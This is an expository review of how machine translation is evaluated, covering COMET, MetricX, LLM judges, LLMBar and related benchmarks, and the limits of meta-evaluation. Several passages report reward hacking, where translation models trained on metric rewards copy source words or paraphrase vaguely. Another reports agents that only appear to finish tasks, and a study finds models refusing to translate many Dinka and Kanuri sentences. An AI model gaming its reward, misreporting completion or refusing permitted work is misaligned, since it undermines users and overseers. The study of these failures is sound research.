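COMET did much better in the same experiments. Training on it raised the English–German model's COMET score by 13% and its score on a related metric, UniTE, by about 11%. BLEU fell by 15%, but Yan and colleagues think this may only mean that the translations changed the wording and kept the meaning. So the outputs missing from COMET's training data don't necessarily cause a translator trained on it to collapse.

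Training on learned metrics has since become common. *R1-T1* (2025) trains a model to reason before it translates, and rewards it according to how COMET scores the translation against a reference. *RIVAL* (2025) lists several other such systems, including one that uses XCOMET to reward or penalise individual words. The paper also describes the general risk of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward without achieving the intended goal.

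*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a result similar to the earlier ones on copied sources. When the training reward consisted only of COMETKiwi and COMET scores, those scores stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. The paper attributes this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Copying source words is a failure to translate, whereas a fall in BLEU alone could have been harmless, as it may have been in the 2023 experiments.

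MetricX has similar weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases in which MetricX's reference-free scores are wrong, calls them "holes", and reports that they lead to reward hacking when developers train translation models on the metric. UvA-MT would be an even riskier reward. In *MSLC25*, Knowles and colleagues found that UvA-MT scored an almost entirely nonsensical system about as highly as good WMT entries. They warn that such errors could affect translation models trained on these metrics, especially early in training.

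*Translation with Thought* solved this problem by adding BLEU to the reward, after which BLEU and COMET rose together for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. BLEU helps here because words copied from the source seldom match a reference in another language. It would protect much less against a model that learned to answer short questions in full sentences, since those answers can score higher on BLEU than a correct translation.

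## Language models as judges

BLEU and COMET don't take the user's instruction as input, but an LLM judge's prompt can include it. A judge given "Translate this into German" and the Canberra reply has enough information to detect that the reply isn't a translation. Whether it detects this depends on the rest of the prompt and on how much weight the model gives the instruction when the output is well written.

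### What the judge receives

In *single-output scoring*, the judge gives one output a grade, such as 70 out of 100. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A pairwise verdict only ranks the outputs, so if one model answers the question about Australia and another writes a poem about it, the judge can still pick a winner even though neither model translated anything. Single-output scoring can give both outputs low grades, but a grade doesn't explain the failure unless the judge is also prompted for a reason. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which output comes first, so careful researchers run each comparison in both orders.

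The contents of a judge's prompt matter more for assessing task fidelity than whether the judge scores outputs or compares them. Some judges receive the user's full instruction, while others receive only a list of qualities to rate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts from studies that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. One prompt asks which of two summaries is "more fluent relative to the passage". If one of the two texts were an elegantly written letter to the article's author instead of a summary, the judge could correctly choose it as more fluent, even though it failed the task.

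GEMBA-style scoring prompts the judge to rate a translation but doesn't include the user's request. If the user asked for a two-line German summary of an English article, the judge would give a good summary a low score because it would treat it as a translation with most of the text missing. The same output would get the same low score if the user had asked for a full translation, but in that case the score would be correct. The judge needs the user's instruction to distinguish the two cases.

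### LLMBar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether judges that receive the instruction use it well. Its benchmark, LLMBar, contains 419 instructions, each with one output that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. The judge has to pick the output that follows the instruction.

The 100 *natural* pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers edited or discarded any pair in which neither output was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are *adversarial*, meaning that the researchers built them to mislead judges. The largest group, called Neighbor, shows how this works:

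1. For an instruction I, a program searches the same dataset for an instruction I′ that is similar but not too similar. It measures similarity with a neural network and picks the closest match below a threshold ε: I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ with sim(I, I″) < ε.
2. A weak model, usually a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, responds to I. This is the correct output.
3. The dataset's existing response to I′, from a stronger model or a person, becomes the incorrect output.
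4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compare the outputs in both orders. If most of the eight verdicts are right, the pair is too easy and the researchers drop it.
5. The researchers check the remaining pairs by hand and correct or remove faulty ones.

If the instruction were "Write a title for this article", the incorrect output might be a polished summary of the article. Many Neighbor pairs therefore come close to testing task fidelity directly, since the incorrect output is a competent response to a different request. Others probably come closer to testing for constraint violations, because two similar instructions can ask for the same kind of text on different topics.

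The table groups the remaining adversarial pairs by the source of the incorrect output and shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, under three prompts. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Group | Pairs | Source of the incorrect output | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules, criteria and own response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
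| Neighbor | 134 | Good response to a similar instruction | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's response to an altered instruction, which GPT-4 wrote | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect response | 76.6% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers | 75.0% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 did worst on the Neighbor pairs, choosing the response to the wrong instruction more than a third of the time even though the prompt included the right one. Adding a few general rules, such as prioritising whether the output "honestly executes the instruction", raised its accuracy on these pairs by more than 14 points. Evidently GPT-4 could already detect many of the wrong responses but hadn't rejected them for that fault.

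With the third prompt, GPT-4 first writes criteria for the specific instruction, as well as its own response to use as a reference. This improved its results further on the Neighbor pairs but lowered them by five points on the GPTOut pairs, although 47 pairs are too few to conclude much from a drop of that size.

Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict also lowered its average accuracy over the four adversarial groups, from 80.8% with the rules alone to 76.6% with the rules and an explanation. Zeng and colleagues report that the explanations were often even more biased towards the output with better surface quality.

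People found the pairs much easier to judge. Two researchers who hadn't built the pairs judged each of 80 sampled items and agreed on 94% of them, including 95% of the adversarial ones. On MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, human raters agree only 63% of the time. Differences in taste therefore can't easily explain the errors on LLMBar.

Weaker judges did far worse. ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 70B and Falcon 180B scored near or below chance on the adversarial pairs, though ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because the researchers had filtered the pairs against it. Zeng and colleagues also tested *reward models*, which developers train on preferences between outputs and use to score a language model's outputs during training. A reward model trained on human preferences was right on 38% of the adversarial pairs. Another, trained on preferences from language models, was right on only 18% of the Neighbor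 pairs.

These figures don't measure how often, in ordinary use, a judge would overlook an output that does the wrong task. The filter was designed to remove easy cases, and in the Neighbor group the wrong output usually came from a better writer.

### How newer judges do on LLMBar

Two studies ran newer judges on all 419 pairs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked what happens to a score when a developer replaces the judge. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) translated the pairs to check whether the verdicts changed. The GPT-4 rows in this table average the results above over all the pairs.

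| Judge | Accuracy on all pairs | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain prompt | 76.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | Yin |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | Yin |
| GPT-4 (2023), best prompt | 87.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | Yin |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | Yang and colleagues |
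| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | Yin |

The studies used different prompts, and Yin gives half credit for ties, so small differences between their scores mean little. Still, several newer models match or beat GPT-4 with its best prompt, and the top two are within about four points of the human agreement rate. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

The Neighbor pairs remain harder than the natural ones. Yin's four judges averaged 80.6% on them and 92.7% on the natural pairs. The judges therefore still chose a wrong-task output with good surface quality about one time in five.

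Small judges remain weak, which matters because developers often use them to save money. *VERA* (2026), which describes a way to retrain a judge periodically, reports average accuracy on the adversarial groups of 65% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 14 billion. The best alternative training methods gave 60% and 57%, respectively.

### Newer tests of instruction following

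LLMBar no longer separates strong judges well. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) say it is close to saturation and offer a harder test, *IF-RewardBench*, with 842 instructions, each with a checklist of conditions and about seven responses. For most instructions, people decided whether each response met each condition, and software did so for the rest. The judge being tested makes the same decisions, and its decisions are also used to rank the responses.

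The table gives separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for finding conditions that a response met and conditions that it broke. The last column shows how well the ranking matches the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Judge | F1, met | F1, broken | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
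| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The models fall behind people mainly at recognising broken conditions. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score is 0.04 below people's for conditions that a response met and 0.25 below for those it broke. Responses broke only about a quarter of the conditions, and a rarer category usually gets a lower F1 score, but this affects people as well as models. Judges did better on conditions about numbers and format than on those about style or the social situation.

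In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tested judges on single yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it includes a required item. They kept only questions on which four judge models had disagreed. If the four agreed on a second attempt, the question went into the easy set. If they still disagreed but two stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same verdict, it went into the hard set with that verdict as the correct answer.

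On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. The o3 result is hard to interpret because o3 helped set the answers. Two people who checked a sample from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of the answers, so scores in the mid-80s may be about as high as this test can usefully measure. The hard set also consists of disputed cases, and GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy set.

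Of the question types in *RubricEval*, "task completion" is closest to task fidelity. Three of the four judges that Pan and colleagues examined by question type did worse on it than on average. GPT-4o scored 66% compared with its average of 71%, o3-mini 72% compared with 81%, and Qwen3-235B 74% compared with 78%. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 86% on both. The researchers suggest that task-completion questions lack clear criteria, which is plausible for "Did the response solve the user's problem?" but much less so for "Is this a translation?"

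### Changing the language of the comparison

A judge of translations has to work across languages, but LLMBar is entirely in English, so Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini translate every item into Chinese and into a natural mixture of Chinese and English. Yin told the model to preserve every error, because a translation that fixed the worse output would make the original answer key wrong. Each of the four judges then compared the outputs in all three versions, in both orders.

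Switching from the English version to another changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the version. Accuracy fell by less, between 1.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash on the mixed version) and 6 points (GPT-4.1 Mini on the Chinese version), because many of the changes cancelled out: some wrong verdicts became right while some right ones became wrong. An average over a test set would hide most of this instability, but all of it would affect a developer who uses the verdicts individually, for instance to filter training data.

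The judges weren't simply favouring English. When Yin gave them the same good answer in both languages, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise preferred the Chinese version more often. Changing the language changed about as many verdicts as swapping the order of the two outputs in English, which changed 9.3% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 13.6% of Claude Haiku's.

Some of the changes may come from faults in the translations. A mechanical check flagged 19 items with suspicious differences in length or numbers. With those items excluded, the judges still changed 9.1% to 13.8% of their verdicts, although such a check can't detect subtle changes of meaning.

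### Where judges and people disagree

LLMBar uses pairs of outputs in which one is clearly the correct choice. Ordinary outputs are less clear-cut, and language model judges can agree with people less about how well these outputs follow instructions than about their other qualities.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to make a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, in response to a general prompt, such as "Tell a story". A judge based on OLMo2-32B rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the prompt, and including the concept. To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 of the texts themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

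| Quality | Kappa | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept included | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

The judge looks much less reliable on instruction following than on fluency, but a single pattern accounts for most of the gap. In 176 cases, the human raters gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most were like the response to "Explain a belief", which began by defining a belief as "a deep, personal conviction". The raters expected an explanation of a particular belief and considered a definition of the word a faulty response, while the judge accepted it. Counting these 176 cases as agreement would raise the share of identical ratings from 69% to 84%, almost the same as for fluency.

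Macocco and colleagues conclude that, apart from this mismatch, the judge agrees with people about as well on instruction following as on the other qualities. The numbers support this, but the mismatch is a disagreement about what the prompt meant, and task fidelity depends on that meaning. The judge's reading is understandable, since "Explain a belief" is a strange request and could be a clumsy way of asking what a belief is. The low kappa may therefore reflect vague prompts as much as a lenient judge.

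Small judge models have problems that vague prompts don't explain. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) collected 300 responses from GPT-2, an old and weak model, and had nine people and two locally run models score them out of 100. The people's scores were almost perfectly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.97. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored the responses 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 10 points higher.

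On instruction-following questions, the judges' correlations with human judgements were 0.46 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B. On factual questions, they were 0.59 and 0.68. These estimates are rough because each category had only 60 responses. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92%, so repeating a judgement would have made the judges seem more reliable than they were.

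### Explanations for leniency

Researchers have proposed several reasons why judges overrate outputs that don't follow the instruction.

*Length* bias is the most familiar, and the evidence suggests it matters mainly for weak judges. Yang and colleagues added a harmless, generic piece of text to outputs from LLMBar and measured how much this affected the verdicts. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B but only about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. In Tiwari's study, length made almost no difference even though the judges were small, and correcting for it only moved LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with human judgments from 0.275 to 0.265. However, GPT-2's responses averaged just 130 characters, so the judges had little chance to reward long-windedness.

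The evidence that polish misleads judges is stronger. LLMBar's Neighbor pairs match a well-written response to the wrong instruction with a plainer response to the right one, and the adversarial pairs were hard for every judge in the 2023 study. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medical applications, also reports that judges confuse surface features with substance. Even outputs with no real content can win judged comparisons.

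Polish can't fully explain the judges' errors, though. In *IF-RewardBench*, all responses to an instruction come from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, but the judges still missed many broken conditions.

A third explanation is that judges apply their own criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues, who found that models often rely on their own understanding of a quality such as fluency, even when the prompt defines it differently, and that they confuse separate qualities. They also cite Feuer and colleagues, who found that judges give some criteria much more weight than others without being told to. A judge that gives most weight to helpfulness and correctness could rate the Canberra reply highly, because the reply is true and useful to someone who wants to know the capital. The healthcare review reports that judges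 may even "alter the task definition itself".

A judge's criteria can also shift from one comparison to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair among six answers to the same question. When all six came from one model, and so were similar in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. The researchers call this *situational preference*, and they think the judge has no fixed standard for the question and uses a different one for each pair. People weren't very consistent on the harder comparisons either.

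In most of these studies, the good and bad outputs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a wrong verdict. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) avoids this with a perturbation test, which adds a known error to a good output and counts how often the judge misses it. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so taste can't explain a missed error, and length and polish have little influence. Yang and colleagues' padding test does the reverse by making a change that should have no effect.

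Perturbation tests work better for constraint violations than for outputs that perform the wrong task. A researcher can delete a required term and leave the rest of a translation intact, but replacing a translated question with an answer changes the whole text. A judge that misses the deleted term might still detect that the answer isn't a translation, so a high miss rate on small faults doesn't imply a similar rate on wrong-task outputs.

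### Better models and better questions

On LLMBar, stronger judges have largely overcome these problems. Bias has fallen too. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the outputs changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of those from MiniMax's models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96).

But a newer model isn't always a better judge. Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain from one MiniMax release to the next on LLMBar or three other datasets. Responses from stronger models are also harder to judge. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges ranked these responses less accurately, probably because they were better and more alike.

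Taking several votes from the same judge requires fewer resources, but the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model made nearly the same mistakes each time. Wen and colleagues found a larger gain with GLM-4.6, whose ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes. Voting can remove random errors but not a judge's consistent preference for polished responses that answer the wrong question.

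Explicit rubrics address the problem of judges applying their own criteria. Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its own rubric for each question reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges ranked responses better with a checklist of conditions than by overall comparison, and weaker judges improved the most. Llama 3.3 70B's ranking score rose from 0.054 to 0.238, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.513 to 0.572.

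Stricter instructions can also replace one kind of error with another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested prompts of different lengths on judgements of whether answers were accurate. From the shortest prompt to the longest, accuracy barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.0%, but leniency, which appears to mean the share of a judge's errors that were too generous, fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. If so, generous errors fell from about 330 to 249, while harsh ones rose from about 76 to 226. Although accuracy didn't improve, the change may suit a developer who mainly wants to reject outputs that do the wrong task.

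There is also evidence that giving judges more information doesn't help at all. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an AI agent had only appeared to finish a task, such as changing a customer's booking. It used AUC, as in the test of ROUGE on instruction-following, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 without the full task specification and 0.632 with it. On a second benchmark, the same judge did worse than chance without the task (0.368), and worse still with the task (0.289) or with a checklist (0.274). The judges took long and complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success.

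This result is a reason to worry about relying on a longer prompt, but it applies only partly to text generation. A model judging an agent must work out from a log whether the right record changed, whereas a model judging the Canberra reply only needs to compare two sentences that clearly show the fault.

The most promising change is to ask the judge separately whether the output does the requested task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) already includes a rubric for this, written for LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. It tells the judge to check for an "exact task match" and to penalise an output that solves a similar task instead. But the rubric's author knew which fault to expect, and the same paper uses a different rubric for the GPTInst pairs. A developer testing a new system does not know in advance which faults to expect, so every evaluation would have to include the question.

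Pan and colleagues show why the question should also have its own call to the model. They compared asking all the questions about a response at once with asking each one separately, and they varied whether the judge explained its reasoning first. These are the accuracies on a sample of easy and hard questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions at once, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
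| All questions at once, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One question per call, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One question per call, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Reasoning helped here, although it had hurt GPT-4 on LLMBar. A likely explanation is that polish is less able to influence the reasoning when the question is narrow. When a judge has to explain which of two outputs is better, its explanation can lead it to choose the more elegant one, but elegance has no bearing on whether an output is in German or includes three examples.

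Asking each question separately also makes the choice of judge matter less. When Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same model's responses with all questions at once and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 judged 55% of conditions met and GPT-4o judged 80% met. With one question per call and reasoning, the three judges' results ranged from 62% to 74%. This method takes more computation, because every question needs its own call and the reasoning adds text to each.

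Checking task fidelity alone takes one extra call per output, and the judge's answer identifies the fault, which an overall score can't do. The judge can still be wrong. In WMT's 2024 test suite, GPT-4o mini labelled faithful translations as answers because the source text contained an answered question. The judge's prompt therefore needs to include the source as well as the instruction, and to state that questions and commands in the source are part of the text to translate.

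## Why tests of metrics rarely reveal the problem

chrF scores the Canberra reply 25 points above a correct translation, and COMET-22 takes off only 0.025 when a user asks for Ukrainian and gets Russian. Both are still standard baselines at WMT, because both agree fairly well with human ratings. Comparing a metric's scores with people's ratings of the same outputs is called *meta-evaluation*, and it is the main way researchers decide which metrics to trust. What it can reveal depends on how they measure agreement and which outputs they include.

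### Measures of agreement

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

Here mᵢ and hᵢ are the metric's score and the human score for output i, and m̄ and h̄ are their averages. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means none.

*Pairwise accuracy* is simpler. At the system level, it is the share of system pairs in which the metric's average scores and the average human ratings favour the same system. Many pairs are too close to call, so WMT now uses *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares degrees of confidence. If the human ratings give 0.95 confidence that system A is better than system B, and the metric's scores give 0.60, the metric earns 1 − |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.65 for that pair instead of a full point.

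At the segment level, the pairs are translations of the same source:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Human annotators often give two translations the same score, but a learned metric almost never does, so it would get nearly every tied pair wrong. *Tie calibration* fixes this by treating metric scores as tied when they differ by less than some margin. Researchers choose the margin that maximizes the metric's accuracy.

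The scores in this example are invented, with human penalties in the style of MQM:

| Output | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien? | 0 | 0.91 |
| Wie lautet Australiens Hauptstadt? | 0 | 0.90 |
| Was sein die Hauptstadt von Australien? | −1 | 0.84 |
| Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra. | −25 | 0.86 |

Four outputs make six pairs. The metric orders four of them correctly. It misses the tie between the two good translations, and it puts the Canberra reply above the ungrammatical translation. Its accuracy is therefore 4/6, or 67%. With a margin of 0.02 the top two scores count as tied, and accuracy rises to 5/6, or 83%. (The other two scores differ by exactly 0.02, which is not less than the margin.)

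Pairwise accuracy ignores how bad a mistake is. This metric gets one pair wrong by ranking an answer above a translation, and that pair would count the same if the human scores had been −1 and −2. Pearson's correlation does take severity into account. It is only 0.39 for these four outputs, and it would be 0.98 if the metric had given the Canberra reply 0.60. But WMT's two main measures for quality scores in 2025 were both forms of pairwise accuracy.

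None of these measures checks whether a metric's scores are at the right level. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave both correlation and accuracy unchanged. They also don't check whether the metric can diagnose a failure, so a metric can do very well in meta-evaluation without being able to reject or identify an output that performs the wrong task.

### The argument from sampling

Even ranking gets only a weak test, if the following argument is right:

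1. Researchers validate metrics on outputs from competent translation systems.
2. Wrong-task outputs are rare among them.
3. So a metric's treatment of wrong-task outputs hardly affects its measured agreement with people, and high agreement says little about that treatment.

If 1% of outputs do the wrong task, about 2% of pairs contain such an output. A metric that improved from 81% to 99% accuracy on those pairs would gain less than 0.4 percentage points in overall accuracy. If the rate were 0.1%, the gain would be under 0.04 points, too small to notice.

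The arithmetic is sound, so the argument stands or falls with its premises.

### Which outputs the tests contain

WMT supplies most of the data for validating translation metrics. Lavie and colleagues report that for 2025 the organisers used outputs from about 20 systems per language pair, chosen largely by automatic scores, with a slight preference for small models with public weights. A system that often answered its source in the wrong language, or ignored the source altogether, would have scored badly and might not have been selected. This is somewhat circular, because faults that the automatic metrics penalise heavily become rarer in the data used to test metrics.

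"Competent" is too strong for the whole sample, though. The organisers wanted a wide range of quality and chose source texts that are hard to translate, and small models do the wrong task more often than large ones. The organisers also limited human evaluation to the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. That probably helps to catch refusals and unrelated text, which look nothing like the other systems' translations, but it would help less with the Canberra reply, which closely resembles them.

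Developers who tune a metric on a sample don't see the failures that the sample lacks. Garland and Berger tuned their LLM judge for the 2026 competition on two language pairs from earlier years, and admit to "the cardinal sin of extrapolating" from data that may not be representative. They had no rated translations for Northern Sámi, so they treated 1,000 segments as error-free and damaged another 1,000 with random punctuation errors, missing words, extra words and pieces of the source text. Neither of them speaks Northern Sámi, and they don't claim that this matches real data. Of the errors they added, only the inserted source text, which is a partial form of copying, resembles a wrong-task output.

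### How rare wrong-task outputs are

For major languages and strong models, rarity is a reasonable assumption, as the low failure rates of the larger Gemma 3 models suggest.

The assumption fails badly for some smaller languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) counts outputs in which a model stated that it couldn't translate. For Dinka, a language of South Sudan, Claude refused 45% of sentences in one direction and 62% in the other, while GPT-4o refused 24% and 3%. Claude also refused more than a third of the Kanuri sentences in both directions. Gemini didn't refuse, but it returned nothing for many sentences. A refusal may well be better than an invented translation, and one of Claude's mentions the risk of "significant errors", but it is still not a translation, and refusals at these rates would dominate the results of any accurate evaluation.

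WMT's 2025 and 2026 competitions included none of these languages, but they added others with little training data, including Maasai, Ladin and Northern Sámi. The sample may therefore now contain more refusals.

The kind of failure has changed as well. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues on *hallucinations*, meaning output with no basis in the source. Older translation systems tended to repeat themselves or produce babble. LLMs produced different hallucinations, "mostly consisting of off-target translations, overgeneration, and even failed attempts to translate" ("off-target" means in the wrong language). Ratings from before LLMs therefore include plenty of bad translations, but often with different faults. The paper also describes earlier work in which reference-free metrics could detect repetition but missed text detached from the source.

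So wrong-task outputs are rare in most of the data that researchers use to validate metrics, partly because of the languages and systems it covers.

### An experiment with MetricX-24

The best evidence for the argument's conclusion comes from the developers of a leading metric. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) at Google built MetricX-24, which predicts a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 25 and can use the source, a reference or both. They trained it first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM ratings, adding synthetic examples of failures at both stages to make it more robust.

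Most of these examples came from altering existing WMT data. In the examples of fluent but unrelated output, for instance, a human translation of some other text replaces the original translation and is labelled with the worst score. Other examples leave out part of the text, add to it or lack punctuation.

They then tested how often different versions of the metric scored unrelated text below the genuine translation:

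| Extra training data | Unrelated text scored lower |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| Direct assessments in the second stage | 92.1% |
| Synthetic examples | 99.1% |
| Both | 98.7% |

Without the additions, the metric scored the unrelated text higher in 19% of pairs. A person who reads both languages would hardly ever make that mistake. With both additions, the error rate fell to 1.3%.

The change barely affected the result of the usual test, segment-level accuracy against human ratings, which fell from 61.17% to 61.11% for English–German. A developer who looked only at that number would have had a slight reason to prefer the version that makes the mistake about 15 times as often.

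This comes close to showing directly that two metrics can agree equally well with people and still score a gross failure very differently. But the results also show that ordinary ratings teach a metric something about unrelated text, since even the weakest version was right about four times in five, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training on direct assessments removed more than half of the errors without any synthetic examples. Direct assessments go back to 2015 and cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM ratings start in 2020 and cover only a few, so the direct assessments presumably include more very bad translations. A broader sample of human ratings is therefore a partial remedy.

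None of the synthetic examples is an answer to the source, and the results for unrelated text may not apply to answers. Unrelated text differs from the source in almost every way, while the Canberra reply has the same topic, the same place name and most of the same words as a correct translation. A metric could learn to give low scores for a change of subject without learning to do so for a change from a question to a statement. The test examples are also of the same kinds as the training examples, which makes the test easier.

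### What MetricX-25 kept

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) kept the synthetic examples in both stages, again on the grounds that standard WMT data contains too few translations of these kinds. The metric's developers thus in effect endorse the premise about rarity.

They also began naming the source and target languages in the metric's input, to help it detect when leaving text untranslated is appropriate and to handle translation between dialects. In principle, this removes one of the blind spots of earlier learned metrics. But MetricX-25 still overrated wrong-language and empty outputs in the tests by Knowles and colleagues, so training on some kinds of failure evidently doesn't protect a metric against all of them.

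Juraska and colleagues removed the cap of 25 on penalties because ordinary errors in a translation of several paragraphs can add up to more than 25 points. They kept the cap for the synthetic examples and call this a small discrepancy, since most of the examples are single sentences. In a long document, though, a complete failure could get a milder label than a real attempt at translation with many errors.

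The paper's main results for MetricX-25 are also measures of agreement with human ratings, taken from WMT's 2024 competition. Segment-level accuracy rose from 53.2% for MetricX-24 to 55.5% for English–German, and from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese. These figures can't be compared with the 61% above, which comes from different test data. The gains are solid, but the MetricX-24 experiment is a reason not to treat them as evidence of how MetricX-25 handles unrelated text or answered questions.

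### What averaging hides

System-level scores have an additional problem, because averaging dilutes rare failures before anyone compares the systems. Suppose two systems translate 1,000 segments and a metric like COMET scores them:

- System A translates everything and averages 0.840.
- System B averages 0.850 on 970 segments. On the other 30 it does the wrong task, and the metric gives those outputs 0.45 each.

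System B's average is (970 × 0.850 + 30 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 0.838. The metric applies a heavy penalty of 0.40 to every wrong-task output, but the two systems' averages differ by only 0.002.

Most developers would reasonably call that a tie. The organisers of WMT's 2024 metrics competition studied how large a difference in metric scores must be to be meaningful. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human MQM scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve relating significance to the difference in metric scores. For COMET-22, an 80% chance of a significant human difference required a gap of 0.018 for English–German, 0.017 for English–Spanish and 0.021 for Japanese–Chinese. For BLEU, the same chance required a gap of 5.4 points for English–German, far more than the two points researchers often treat as notable.

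The gap between systems A and B is about a ninth of the English–German threshold of 0.018. Even if the metric gave all 30 wrong-task outputs a zero, System B would average 0.8245, and the gap of 0.0155 would still be below the threshold. If each wrong-task output scored 0.45, System B would need to do the wrong task on 70 of 1,000 segments to reach the threshold.

These thresholds are rough. When the organisers left out each system in turn, fitted the curve to the rest and tested it on the omitted system, the precision for COMET-22 in English–German ranged from 50% to 100%. The thresholds also come from ordinary competition systems, whose scores differ mostly because of many small errors rather than a few complete failures.

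Averaging dilutes human scores in the same way. If annotators gave System B's wrong-task outputs a zero, its human average would also drop by only a few points. A metric that missed all of these outputs might then put the two systems in the wrong order, but with 20 systems in the competition, that is one pair out of 190. Under soft pairwise accuracy, the metric would lose only part of the credit for that pair, because the human ratings wouldn't separate the two systems with much confidence either.

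### WMT's findings in 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, strong LLM judges did best at the system level, where the task is to identify the better of two translation systems. At the segment level, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. These baselines compare an output with a reference, and YiSi-1 and BERTScore do so using numerical representations of words. All three beat the trained metrics that had led in recent years. The organisers offer some analysis but say they don't yet fully understand the result.

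A metric can agree well with human judgments overall and still miss instruction-following failures. chrF scores the Canberra reply higher than a correct translation, yet it came close to the top of a segment-level ranking based on 16 language pairs. This was possible because questions that systems answered instead of translating made up, at most, a tiny part of the test.

The same report contains a much less reassuring result from the challenge sets, which researchers build to expose weaknesses. Lavie and colleagues list "fluent but semantically irrelevant content" among the major weaknesses that remain in current evaluation systems. The organisers therefore know about the problem, but the challenge sets are a separate task and don't count towards the main ranking.

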